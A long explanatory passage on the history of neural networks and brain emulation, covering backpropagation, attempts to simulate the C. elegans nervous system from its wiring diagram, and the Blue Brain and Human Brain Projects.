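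Dreyfus and Dreyfus look for a deeper cause in philosophy. They think most AI researchers had inherited a belief, going back to Descartes and Leibniz, that understanding something means breaking it into simple elements, and that a network whose units stand for nothing in particular conflicted with this belief. Minsky and Papert's stated aim of dispelling a "holistic" misconception is some evidence for this. But Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking symbolic AI on similar grounds since the 1960s, and limited computing power also explains much of the same history.

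In a 1996 article, the sociologist Olazaran argued that the "official" lesson of *Perceptrons*, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution. He holds that scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way, and that a controversy ends when one side gathers enough allies and resources to get its interpretation accepted. In his view, the winner's technical superiority is a product of this process, so it cannot explain why that side won.

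Competition for funding explains the lesson researchers drew from the perceptron theorem well, but not the theorem itself. No amount of funding would have produced weights that let a single layer compute exclusive-or. Researchers could dispute whether this limit mattered for larger networks, and the revival of the 1980s showed that many of them had drawn the wrong conclusion. Their conclusion may still have been reasonable in 1969, when nobody could point to a good way to train a multilayer network. Competition probably did the most harm by leaving so few people to look for one.

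Papert disliked the simpler versions of this story. In an essay reproduced by Daily Papert as *One AI or Many?*, he called the standard history a fairy tale about two sister sciences, in which he had a part. He thought its romance added to the excitement around neural networks.

### Backpropagation

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation, the missing method for training multilayer networks, widely known. It calculates how much each weight in a network contributes to the error, working back layer by layer from the output.

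All-or-nothing units make this difficult, because a small change to a weight usually changes nothing at the output. The remedy is a unit whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its input s increases:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The slope of this curve is output × (1 − output), so one can calculate how much a small change in the input will change the output.

Suppose the correct answer is 1 and the network gives 0.5. The error is 0.5 and the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the error signal is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Suppose also that a hidden unit, between the input and the output, connects to the output with a weight of 2 and also outputs 0.5. Its share of the error signal is 0.125 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If an input to this hidden unit is 1 and η is 1, the weight on that input rises by 0.0625. If the hidden unit connected to the output with a weight of −2, the weight on its input would fall by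 the same amount.

The network can therefore learn its hidden units, whereas Rosenblatt set his association units at random. For exclusive-or, training can produce the hidden unit that a single layer lacks, which responds when both inputs are on. The perceptron's guarantee does not apply here, because training can end at weights that no small change will improve, even though better weights exist. In practice, the method works well enough that engineers still use it to train language models.

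### What the networks kept from the neuron

A perceptron has many simple units that add up their inputs, fire at a threshold, and learn through changes in the strength of their connections. Rosenblatt also wanted its memory to be spread across the network. The psychologist Karl Lashley had found that, within some regions of the brain, how much tissue he removed sometimes affected an animal's memory more than exactly where he removed it. Similarly, a few faulty connections make a perceptron only slightly worse.

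The list of omissions is much longer. The units have no dendrites, ion channels or neuromodulators, and the basic version does not model time. Training can turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one, which real synapses do not normally do. Backpropagation moved further from biology by sending precise error signals backwards through the same connections, and neuroscientists have found no clear equivalent of this in the brain.

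Physiologists noticed early that there was a gap between these networks and real nervous systems. In a 1966 review that Olazaran quotes, Leon Harmon and Edwin Lewis said that network builders used words like "neuron" and "synapse" loosely and studied problems that were interesting but appeared to be "neurophysiologically irrelevant". Olazaran places Rosenblatt closer to artificial intelligence than to modelling real neurons, although Rosenblatt insisted that he was modelling the brain.

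Random wiring was partly a way of coping with missing data. In 1962 Rosenblatt argued that nobody could check a detailed wiring diagram against real nervous tissue unless methods for examining tissue improved "to a highly improbable degree".

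## The worm C. elegans and its wiring diagram

In 1963, the biologist Sydney Brenner proposed studying *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny transparent worm. By 1986, his colleagues at the Medical Research Council laboratory in Cambridge had traced nearly every connection in its nervous system, the kind of examination Rosenblatt had thought so improbable in his 1962 book. Several groups have since tried to turn this wiring diagram into a working model of the worm. Their models can crawl, back away from a poke or zigzag towards an attractive chemical, but none does more than a few of the things a worm does.

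### Why the worm became the test case

An adult hermaphrodite, the form most laboratories study, has 302 neurons by the usual count, although some recent authors count 300. Biologists have named each neuron and can find it in every worm. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, an essay by a worm researcher, explains that this is impossible in bigger animals because their nervous systems differ too much between individuals. Worms are also cheap to keep, easy to modify genetically and nearly identical in their genes. Any home computer can run a model of 302 neurons, so computing power is not an obstacle.

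The worm's behavior is varied enough to make copying it an interesting test. It switches between roaming and staying put, follows gradients of salt and temperature, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells it has encountered alongside something harmful. If nobody can build a working copy of this animal from a nearly complete wiring diagram, a wiring diagram may not be enough for a bigger brain either.

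### Tracing the wires by hand

John White and his colleagues cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and followed each neuron from print to print with coloured pens. They had hoped a computer would help, but theirs had 64 kilobytes of memory, which was not enough. The work took thirteen years according to the history kept by OpenWorm, a volunteer modelling project, and fifteen according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The report puts the cost at about $16,500 per neuron, or roughly $5 million for the whole worm.

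The 1986 map has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are pores that let current pass between cells. White's group assembled it from slices of three adult hermaphrodites, one larva and one adult male, assuming that the wiring hardly varies between worms. Later maps showed that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, even though largely the same neurons touch each other.

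The map also had a large gap in the ventral nerve cord, which runs along the worm's belly and controls much of its crawling. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (Varshney et al., 2009) filled in missing connections using new electron microscope images. In 2019 another group remapped both sexes and estimated the strength of each synapse from the number of consecutive slices it spanned. Researchers have now mapped the wiring of more individual *C. elegans* worms than of any other species.

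### What the diagram leaves out

Even a perfect map would not be a model. Most worm neurons do not spike, so modellers usually let each cell's voltage vary smoothly. A common equation for neuron i is

C dV_i/dt = −g_leak(V_i − E_leak) − Σ g_gap n_ij (V_i − V_j) − Σ g_syn m_ij s_j (V_i − E_j)

The three terms on the right are the current that leaks through the membrane, the current through gap junctions with each neighbour j, and the current at chemical synapses. A wiring diagram gives n_ij and m_ij, the numbers of gap junctions and synapses between two cells. It does not give the conductances (the three g's), which determine how easily current flows, or s_j, how strongly neuron j is driving its synapses at that moment. It also lacks E_j, the voltage towards which a synapse pulls the receiving cell, which determines whether the synapse excites or inhibits the cell.

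Suppose a cell rests at −35 mV and has a leak conductance of 10 units, and another neuron makes five fully active synapses on it. The cell's voltage then settles at the average of −35 mV and E_j, weighted by the conductances.

| E_j | Conductance of each synapse | Voltage settles at | Change from rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mV | 2 units | −17.5 mV | up 17.5 mV |
| 0 mV | 1 unit | −23.3 mV | up 11.7 mV |
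| −48 mV | 2 units | −41.5 mV | down 6.5 mV |
| −48 mV | 1 unit | −39.3 mV | down 4.3 mV |

All four cases look the same on the map. David Dalrymple, who led one of the attempts below, compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component erased and only the wires left.

### Models from 1991 to 2004

In an essay for Asterisk, the neuroscientist Michael Skuhersky begins the history of worm models with Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös, who modelled crawling in 1991. They calculated how muscle forces, the elasticity of the worm's skin and friction with the ground combine to push it forward. Their simulated worm crawled, but the model covered only mechanics and did not try to reproduce the brain. They proposed that stretch sensors along the body could time the muscle contractions.

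Two much larger plans followed in the late 1990s. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, was to include the worm's body, every neuron, every synapse and all its senses. Its researchers published four papers on pieces of the model in 1997 and 1998 but never finished it. The Perfect C. elegans Project in Tokyo released an initial report in about 1998 and nothing more. Neither project got far enough for anyone to check whether its parameters were right.

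The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University got further, in about 2004. Its team modelled the circuits that control movement and wanted the simulated worm to back away when something poked its head. They knew the wiring but not the strengths of the connections, so they used machine learning to find strengths that produced this response. The simulated worm backed away but did little else. A great many sets of strengths will produce such a simple response, so the success gave little reason to think that the fitted values resembled a real worm's.

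### Nemaload

Dalrymple started Nemaload in 2011 to measure the missing numbers in living worms. He planned to switch neurons on with light, one at a time, using optogenetics, and record how the rest of the nervous system responded. An automated machine would repeat this thousands of times, while a statistical program chose the most informative neuron to try next. He said he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020.

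Dalrymple left the project in 2012, before it had produced a model. *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, collects his later explanations. He said he would not have had to cancel when he did if he had started with a million dollars in funding. But a person who heard him speak at a workshop in 2020 recalled him blaming technical constraints and saying that the necessary technology was possible but nobody was interested in developing it. Both explanations could be true, since money might have paid for the tools. The experiment he planned was a good one, and a group at Princeton later carried out a version of it.

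### OpenWorm

OpenWorm grew out of a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole *C. elegans* brain, which the software engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted on 1 January 2010. A year later, he and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student in San Diego, were gathering volunteers. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) wrote in *OpenWorm* that the project aimed to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. They built the project from separate modules so that contributors could replace one part without disturbing the others.

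The nervous system module, c302, can use anything from integrate-and-fire neurons to detailed compartment models. A second module, Sibernetic, simulates the soft body and the surrounding fluid. The wiring came from electron microscopy, but researchers had recorded only a small subset of the worm's ion channels directly. The modellers borrowed values for the rest from similar channels in other animals.

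The simulated worm can crawl in a basic way, but it cannot follow a smell or learn. In the version that the survey describes, the neurons send signals to the body but receive none back. The project raised $121,000 on Kickstarter in 2014, and a year later Larson told CNN that it was only 20 to 30% of the way there. Skuhersky thinks the project has made no substantial progress since then towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, and blames a lack of data.

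OpenWorm is still active, however. In 2026 its contributors wrote 28 design documents for a model with all 302 neurons, neuropeptides and eventually all 959 non-germ cells of the adult body. They plan to check the model against recordings from single cells, measured signalling between neurons, and the movements of real worms. Other researchers also use the existing software. *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can make scientific discoveries, lets the agents inject current into c302's neurons or remove connections and see what changes. The agents' discoveries are about the model and may not hold for real worms.

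### BAAIWorm

At a computational neuroscience meeting in 2019, Eli Shlizerman and Jimin Kim presented a model of 279 neurons with muscles and a body, in which outside forces on the body also changed the neural activity. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University published in 2024, has fewer neurons but describes each in much more detail. Its simulated body and surroundings also send signals back to the brain, and its numbers come from several places:

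| Part of the model | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|
| Shapes and wiring of 136 neurons | Measured, partly by way of OpenWorm's models |
| Electrical behaviour of five neurons | Checked against direct recordings |
| Electrical behaviour of the other 131 | Borrowed from neurons with similar functions |
| Strength and sign of each connection | Fitted to recordings of activity across the brain |
| Body, with 96 muscles | Built from anatomical data |

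In *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, Zhao and colleagues write that their network was "only structurally accurate" before fitting, with no realistic activity. After fitting, they compared how strongly the activity of pairs of neurons rose and fell together in the model and in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This mainly measures how well the fitting worked, because the model was fitted to the same kind of data.

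The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. When Zhao and colleagues removed the neurons' fibres or the connections between them, the neural activity changed and the worm moved forward less well. The simulated worm has no other behaviours and cannot learn. It includes 136 of the real worm's 302 neurons (45%), far below the 90% needed for a whole brain emulation. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one behavioural regime rather than a digital twin of the worm's nervous system.

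Realistic movement is also weaker evidence for a brain model than it looks. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) got realistic walking from a simulated fly's body by connecting it to a worm connectome through a separate, trained network.

### Following signals through a living worm

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly measured how signals pass between neurons, which earlier modellers had guessed or fitted. The Princeton group bred worms in which every neuron carried a protein that activates the cell under purple light, a calcium sensor, and a colour code that identifies the cell. Every 30 seconds they shone a laser on one neuron for a third to half a second and recorded how the others responded. They did this for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms, which were awake but could hardly move.

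The recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 ordered pairs, about two thirds of all those possible. Some pairs were recorded only once and others up to 59 times. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the response was consistent enough to conclude that a signal had travelled from one neuron to the other. Many of the remaining 94% passed neither the test for a connection nor the separate test for its absence, so they may still be connected. About 11% of the connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition has no visible effect on a neuron that is already silent.

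A signal may pass through several neurons before reaching another, so Randi and colleagues could not compare their results directly with the synapse counts. They built a model like the equation above, taking the numbers of synapses from the connectome and estimating the signs from the genes each neuron uses. They then stimulated each neuron in the model and let the signal spread along every path.

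Neuron pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than pairs it predicted would respond weakly or not at all. But many directly wired pairs showed no functional connection, and some pairs responded strongly where the model predicted almost nothing. Across all pairs, the model's R² was below zero, which means its predictions were less accurate than simply predicting the average response for every pair.

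Wrong strengths and signs could have caused this, so Randi and colleagues used a computer to find the best-fitting ones, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. The fit improved but was still poor, and some signals seemed to be travelling outside the wiring.

To test this, they bred worms without a protein that neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other transmitters from large packets called dense-core vesicles. These chemicals can drift through the body to cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and the anatomical model fitted them better than it fitted normal worms, though still badly.

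The neuron RID is the clearest example. It has few outgoing synapses, and the model predicted that the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB would not respond to it. They responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and the shortest wired routes to them depend on single synapses found in only one of four mapped worms.

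Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that had a connection in normal worms but not in the mutants. Many of these signals were as fast as signals between wired neurons. The 53 pairs are only about 4% of the 1,310 connections, so signalling outside synapses may explain a fairly small part of the mismatch. But 53 is a minimum, because the search would miss any pair that also communicates through synapses.

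The most encouraging result came from using the measurements themselves as a model. For each connection, Randi and colleagues calculated a kernel k, which gives the response of neuron j to neuron i's recent activity:

response of j at time t = ∫ k_ij(s) × (activity of i at time t − s) ds

The formula adds up neuron i's past activity, weighting each moment by how much it still matters s seconds later. A simulation built from these kernels was better than either the synapse counts or the anatomical model at predicting which neurons are active together when none are being stimulated. It needed far fewer assumptions, but it does not explain how each connection works.

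The atlas also has limits. The added genes made the worms much less active than normal. When free to move, they averaged 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 in ordinary worms. Responses also varied from trial to trial and sometimes changed sign. Because the experimenters stimulated one neuron at a time, they could not tell what happens when two act together.

### Comparing the two networks

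In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024), Dvali, Seguin and colleagues used the same measurements to compare the overall organisation of the wiring and the signalling. They divided each network into modules, groups of neurons more closely connected to each other than to the rest. The module boundaries in the two networks mostly did not match. The main exception was the pharynx, the worm's muscular throat, whose neurons form a separate group in both.

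They also looked for a "rich club", a set of highly connected neurons that are densely connected to one another. In the published version (2025), the rich clubs of the wiring and the signalling network shared only two neurons, the left and right members of the AVE pair. This suggests that a connectome can be a poor guide even to which neurons matter most, although researchers often assume that hubs in the wiring have the most influence on activity. Any errors in the atlas would carry over to this comparison, so it doesn't independently confirm the atlas.

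Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, used worm connectomes as fixed networks and trained only a small output stage to perform tasks. Randomised networks of the same size often did better. Evolution did not shape the worm's wiring for those tasks, so we can learn little about the worm from this result, but it is a reason not to expect the wiring to do anything special without the worm's own cells and chemistry.

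In a 2026 study, researchers at MIT traced the activity that leads from a smell to a change of direction across the worm's nervous system. According to Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns*, the sequence depends on tyramine, a neuromodulator similar to noradrenaline. Without tyramine, a worm gets stuck in reverse or fails to make the turn it was preparing. The 2025 survey found that no worm simulation accounted for neuropeptides, a much larger family of such signals.

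### Half the neurons, for sixteen minutes

Neuroscientists still cannot watch the worm's whole nervous system at work. In one of the best sets of recordings from freely moving worms, a group at MIT led by Steven Flavell followed about 150 neurons in the head, roughly half the worm's total. They took 1.7 images a second in 16-minute sessions. Some of the signals that Randi and colleagues found take less than a second, so they can begin and end between images. Timothy Mosca, a neuroscientist not involved in the project, told Scientific American that the work was impressive, but noted that the recordings showed activity only in the neurons' nuclei, not in the connections between cells.

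Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict each neuron's activity from earlier activity. Their best networks could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. The survey extrapolates from how the error fell as the researchers added data, and calculates that predicting about two minutes ahead would need some 8,400 worms. At 16 minutes each, this would be 2,240 hours of recording, a lot for one laboratory but not unreasonable for a large programme.

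The extrapolation covers a thirtyfold increase, so it may well be wrong. In *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System* (2024), Simeon and colleagues report that their networks fell short of long-range prediction but that more recordings should help. Even a network that predicted well would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) describes another problem, which more recordings would not solve. The wiring, gene activity and neural activity in today's datasets come from different worms, so nobody can check how a particular neuron's connections and molecules produce its behaviour. The paper proposes recording and stimulating the neurons of a living worm, then mapping the molecules and wiring of the same animal, and repeating this in many worms.

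### A deep obstacle or missing data?

The failure to simulate such a small nervous system looks like a bad sign for brain emulation. In 2011 the programmer Jeff Kaufman reviewed the existing attempts, found that all of them had filled gaps with guesswork or fitted numbers, and concluded that whole brain emulation was probably hundreds of years away. The worm researcher quoted earlier suspects the whole approach is mistaken, because the simulation projects have treated nervous systems like circuits, and nervous systems are probably not like circuits at all.

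The Princeton atlas gives this view some support. Fitting the synaptic strengths did not bring the anatomical model close to the measurements, as it should have if bad estimates of those strengths were the only problem. But the fitted model still used simplified neurons and left out every chemical that travels outside the synapses. Its failure shows that this kind of model is inadequate, but not that every model would fail.

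Skuhersky argues that the earlier projects came too soon. When OpenWorm and Nemaload began, experimenters measured a neuron's electrical properties mainly by attaching an electrode to it, and they could do this for only about three neurons at once. The bright calcium sensors that laboratories now use appeared between 2013 and 2015, and microscopes that scan a living animal with a sheet of light became fast enough at about the same time. He proposes recording neural activity in thousands of worms and having a computer search for equations that explain it, which would yield the missing connection strengths and other parameters for each neuron.

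He is describing his own research programme, and he admits that it may not account for signalling outside synapses or for the detailed shapes of neurons. Still, his explanation fits the history better than the pessimistic one. The projects that stopped all lacked the measurements they needed, so they never tested whether those measurements would be enough. Where researchers measured signals directly, as at Princeton, their predictions improved.

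Timing cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the tools Skuhersky credits are now about ten years old and there is still no recording of 90% of a worm's neurons. Others think poor coordination is part of the problem. In 2021 Larson called for a single institute to bring together the necessary specialists, since no laboratory has all of them. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments, but they did not publish a budget. The 2025 survey found no dedicated organisation doing this work.

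If up to half the synaptic connections differ between individuals, a model fitted to the average of data pooled from thousands of worms may not match any real worm. The model might still crawl and feed correctly, but it would not be a copy of a particular animal.

Kaufman suggested a test that would catch this. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a signal in one way and another group to respond in the opposite way, then scan them and build a model of each. If the models respond as their originals did, the scan has captured something that the individual worms learned. Boyden and Körding suggest the easier check of disabling an ion channel in the model and seeing whether a worm with the same defect changes in the same way. A model that failed such tests despite complete data from the same animals would be much stronger evidence of a deep obstacle than anything in the record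 so far.

Neither outcome would apply directly to other brains. Most of the worm's neurons do not spike, and Randi and colleagues point out that drifting peptides may be unusually effective in such a small body. Distance may make these signals slower or weaker in larger brains, so the worm could be harder to model than one would expect from its 302 neurons.

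## The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005. At the time, laboratories could record from single rat neurons and trace their shapes, but nobody had mapped the wiring of even a cubic millimetre of a mammal's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, so Blue Brain tried to infer the wiring from the neurons' shapes. Researchers who modelled the worm, by contrast, had its wiring but few measurements of how its neurons behaved.

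### How to build a piece of cortex

The team took its neuron shapes from a sample of real cells in young rats, from the area of cortex that handles touch on the hind legs, according to *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations* (Newton and colleagues, 2021). Researchers stained the neurons and traced their branches in three dimensions. They also attached electrodes to cells to see how each kind responded to an electric current. By 2015 they had sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape and layer, and 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour together.

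A program then filled a virtual block of tissue with compartment models of these cells, at the densities researchers had measured in real cortex. The block was a six-sided column about two millimetres deep and less than half a millimetre across.

*Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* (Nolte et al., 2020) describes how the program next wired the neurons together. The program first found every place where one cell's axon touched another's dendrites. Real neurons often touch without forming a synapse, so it had to discard many of these places. It decided how many to keep based on measurements of how many synapses a connected pair of neurons usually shares and of the density of boutons, the swellings on an axon where synapses form.

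Suppose a virtual axon touches other cells' dendrites at 1,000 places, but real axons of that length have only 200 boutons. If each bouton forms one synapse, the program has to discard 800 touches. Suppose also that connected pairs of these cell types usually share five synapses. Discarding touches at random would leave many pairs with just one synapse, so the program mostly keeps touches between pairs that touch in several places. The axon ends up with about 200 ÷ 5 = 40 partners.

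The team ran the finished column on a supercomputer using NEURON, a program that solves the equations for every compartment. They could then do virtual experiments. For example, Newton and colleagues joined seven columns and simulated a technique that uses a dye to show how voltage changes across the cortex.

The last step was to compare the column with real tissue. *Data-Driven Modeling of Cholinergic Modulation of Neural Microcircuits* (Ramaswamy et al., 2018) checked the number of neurons at each depth, the number of synapses per connection, and the size and variability of the voltage change that one neuron causes in another. The first two checks are weak because the program had used cell densities and synapse numbers to build the column, so they show mainly that the program worked as intended. The voltage changes are a better test if the team had not already used the same recordings to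 set synapse strengths.

### The 2015 column

Markram, Muller and colleagues presented the first complete column as a "first-draft" reconstruction in *Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry* (2015). The column had 31,346 neurons, about 8 million connections and about 37 million synapses in 0.29 cubic millimetres.

Dividing these numbers shows that, on average, each connection has four or five synapses and each neuron connects to about 255 of the 31,345 others (0.8%). Each neuron therefore has about 1,200 synapses, whereas a real cortical neuron typically makes several thousand, so most of its partners would lie outside the block. The column thus lacked most of its normal connections, much like a slice of brain in a dish.

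Markram and colleagues reported that the column reproduced the results of a range of experiments in slices and living animals "without parameter tuning". This is an advantage over most of the worm models, whose builders adjusted the connection strengths until the worm behaved correctly. But the phrase applies only to the column as a whole, because the team had already fitted the electrical models of individual cells to recordings.

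The simulations also had a sharp transition between activity in which the neurons fired together in waves and activity in which they fired more independently. Changes in physiological conditions, such as the calcium level in the fluid around the cells, moved the column from one to the other. Markram and colleagues suggested that being near this transition lets cortex process information in different ways. The column had no body and no task, so they did not show it processing information for a purpose.

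### An average rat

The worm's wiring diagram records particular synapses in particular animals, and each can be checked against a photograph. Blue Brain's column has no such original to check against. In *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link*, Reimann and colleagues (2017) used 42 versions of the column. They built seven from each of five rats' layer heights and cell densities, and another seven from averages. These measurements determined roughly how many cells of each type went where, but a program set the connections between cells, which could differ from one version to the next.

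The column might still behave like a typical piece of rat cortex. If only the average pattern of connections matters, 42 different wirings should all produce much the same activity, and a measured connectome would add little. But what a rat has learned probably depends on which of its synapses are strong and which cells they join, and the column contains no record of that. Researchers therefore could not use it for Kaufman's proposed test, in which models of trained worms must respond as the original worms did.

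The column's compartment models and 55 cell shapes go well beyond the minimum for an emulation on the 2025 survey's checklist, but its wiring falls short because it is a statistical prediction, not an accurate connectome. The column contains 31,346 of the rat brain's roughly 200 million neurons, less than 0.02% of the total.

### Was the detail worth it?

Even before the 2015 paper, some neuroscientists doubted that a model of this kind would explain much. In a 2014 essay, Matteo Carandini wrote that putting every subcellular detail into a vast circuit was "not likely to shed light on the underlying computations", and that most of the details were unknown (quoted in Mineault 2026, *The Future of the Brain, past and present*).

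The first complaint matters less for emulation, since a copy of a brain could be faithful even if nobody understood it. The complaint about unknown details is more serious, because a model with thousands of guessed values can be detailed without being faithful. Blue Brain replied that general rules fill most of the gaps, so nobody needs to measure every synapse. The 2015 results give this some support for the experiments the team tried, but they do not show that the rules hold elsewhere.

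The first complaint came up again over a successor to the column, which Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) published in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*. In the assessment that *eLife* prints with each paper, the journal called the results solid but said that "a much smaller portion of the model" would probably have produced them. If so, most of the detail was irrelevant to the questions the researchers asked. It could still matter for other questions, but people who build a large model have to find questions that need the detail.

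### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, with Markram as a director, as one of its first two "flagships", ten-year programmes intended to strengthen European industry as well as science. The other flagship studied graphene. The Human Brain Project drew on Blue Brain and on earlier European work on brain-inspired computers, but Blue Brain continued separately with Swiss funding.

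The official aim was fairly cautious. The grant proposal, quoted in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), promised a computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Markram went much further in public, saying that the project could simulate a human brain at the cellular level within a decade. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, told Scientific American that the project might not have won the money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal" (*Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*).

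In 2014, soon after the project began, Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut a large part of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces thought, perception and memory. A network of 18 laboratories left the project. In July, scientists sent the Commission an open letter saying that the project was badly managed and had partly lost its scientific direction. They asked for a review of its governance and scientific approach, and for an independent steering committee. More than 150 people signed at first, and the total later reached several hundred.

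Markram described the argument as a dispute over money between parts of the project. He also said that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". This was true but a weak defence, because the letter's signatories doubted that the vision was good, and a project that spends public money on behalf of a whole field needs more than its leader's confidence to justify it.

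In September 2014 the project's board set up a mediation, with a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. The board did not wait for the result before changing the leadership. In February 2015 it dissolved the executive committee, which had only three members, and put a bigger body in its place. The mediation report followed in March 2015, although Pipa and colleagues misprint the year as 2014. The committee made these recommendations about the science:

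- Set concrete long-term objectives that the project could achieve in the time it had.
- Concentrate on fewer activities.
- Develop models at several scales that complement one another, along with the computing platforms to run them.
- Bring cognitive neuroscience, and the study of large neural systems, back into the project.
- Keep part of the budget for open competitions, so that outside researchers could join.
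- Describe the project's mission clearly and faithfully.

The last item seems to be a criticism of the early publicity. The project adopted the recommendations and moved towards building tools and databases. In 2016 it launched six platforms, for work such as brain simulation, high-performance computing and robotics. The platforms were largely separate at first, and the project spent much of its remaining time joining them into a single service called EBRAINS. The senior management changed several more times before 2020. Funding ended in September 2023.

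### From €1 billion to €607 million

The Human Brain Project received €607 million, though news reports usually called it a billion-euro project. The higher figure was an announced ten-year total from the EU and other sources. The money came in four phases rather than as a lump sum in 2013, and laboratories competed for grants in each phase.

Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU funding, but Scientific American reports that €406 million came from the EU and €201 million from elsewhere. The Scientific American breakdown is probably right, since it is more specific. Either way, the project received about 61% of the announced total.

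The missing €393 million is probably not why nobody simulated a human brain. Mineault argues that the tools for measuring many of the necessary details did not exist, and that the project never intended to make the measurements. He calls its approach purely computational, which is accurate enough for the simulations but too strong for the whole project, because one group mapped real human brains slice by slice. More money would have paid for bigger computers, but the modellers would still have had to guess the unmeasured details.

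### What the verdicts measure

The Commission asked five outside experts, led by Gordon Pipa, to assess the project after it ended. They were enthusiastic, crediting it with "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience", over 3,000 publications, and an atlas with maps of more than 200 areas of the human brain. Scientific American's report, which first appeared in *Nature*, is much less favorable. It says that the project failed to simulate the whole human brain, and quotes Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, as saying of the results, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

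There is less contradiction here than there seems to be, because the project had several goals.

| Goal | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Build a digital infrastructure for brain research | EBRAINS was running, with over 1,000 datasets and about 250 models |
| Simulate a human brain cell by cell | Not achieved |
| Explain how the human brain works | Many separate findings, no general account |
| Unite European neuroscience | New collaborations, but lasting divisions from the 2014 dispute |

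Pipa and colleagues judge the project by the first goal, which they call its specific objective, and their praise is reasonable by that standard. They do not claim that the project built a brain, and they acknowledge that the human brain is still not fully understood. In 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, but it reopened the competition and awarded €38 million in January 2024.

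The critics mostly had the third goal in mind. Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the open letter, expected ten years of work to produce a conceptual breakthrough and did not see one. David Hansel, who was never a member, complained that the project had no list of reasonable questions to answer, since its goal was simply "to understand the brain". Wolf was hardly neutral, but Frégnac made a similar complaint from inside the project.

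The sociologist Mahfoud (2026), who wrote *A postmortem of the Human Brain Project*, was interested in the fourth goal. She followed the project for nine years and spent six months in Markram's laboratory. She sees a conflict between the project's aim of unifying neuroscience and the variety of approaches within it. Even Pipa and colleagues say that the early dispute left the field partly polarised.

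It is also fair to judge the project by the second goal. The grant proposal did not promise a cell-by-cell human brain, but Markram did, and if O'Leary is right, his promise helped win the funding.

### The brains that the project did simulate

Researchers in the Human Brain Project simulated whole human brains, but only with models that contain no individual neurons.

In these population models, a single variable stands for the average activity of a large group of cells. A typical equation for brain region i is

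τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + S( Σ w_ij r_j(t − d_ij) + I_i )

Here r_i is the region's average firing rate, and I_i is its outside input. The sum adds the activity of every other region j, weighted by the strength w_ij of the connecting fibres and delayed by the time d_ij that signals take to arrive. S is a curve that rises with the input and then levels off. A few hundred such equations can cover a whole brain, and the weights can come from one person's scans.

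Signal delays are one reason to simulate a whole brain. A signal travelling at 5 metres a second takes 2 milliseconds to cross a centimetre, but 30 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres. Project researchers compared models of mouse, monkey and human brains, awake and under anaesthetic. They found differences in how closely the regions synchronised, and attributed them to the longer delays in larger brains.

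Viktor Jirsa and his colleagues combine a model of this kind with an epilepsy patient's scans to estimate where the seizures start, so that surgeons know what to remove. A trial that began in 2019 recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals, and Pipa and colleagues were still waiting for its results in mid-2024. Jirsa calls such models digital twins. They are simulations rather than emulations, since one number per region cannot reproduce what the cells are doing, but surgeons may not need that much detail.

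The cellular work covered only parts of the brain. The largest example Scientific American describes is a map of CA1, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Researchers built it, like Blue Brain's columns, with algorithms that generate wiring rather than by tracing every cell.

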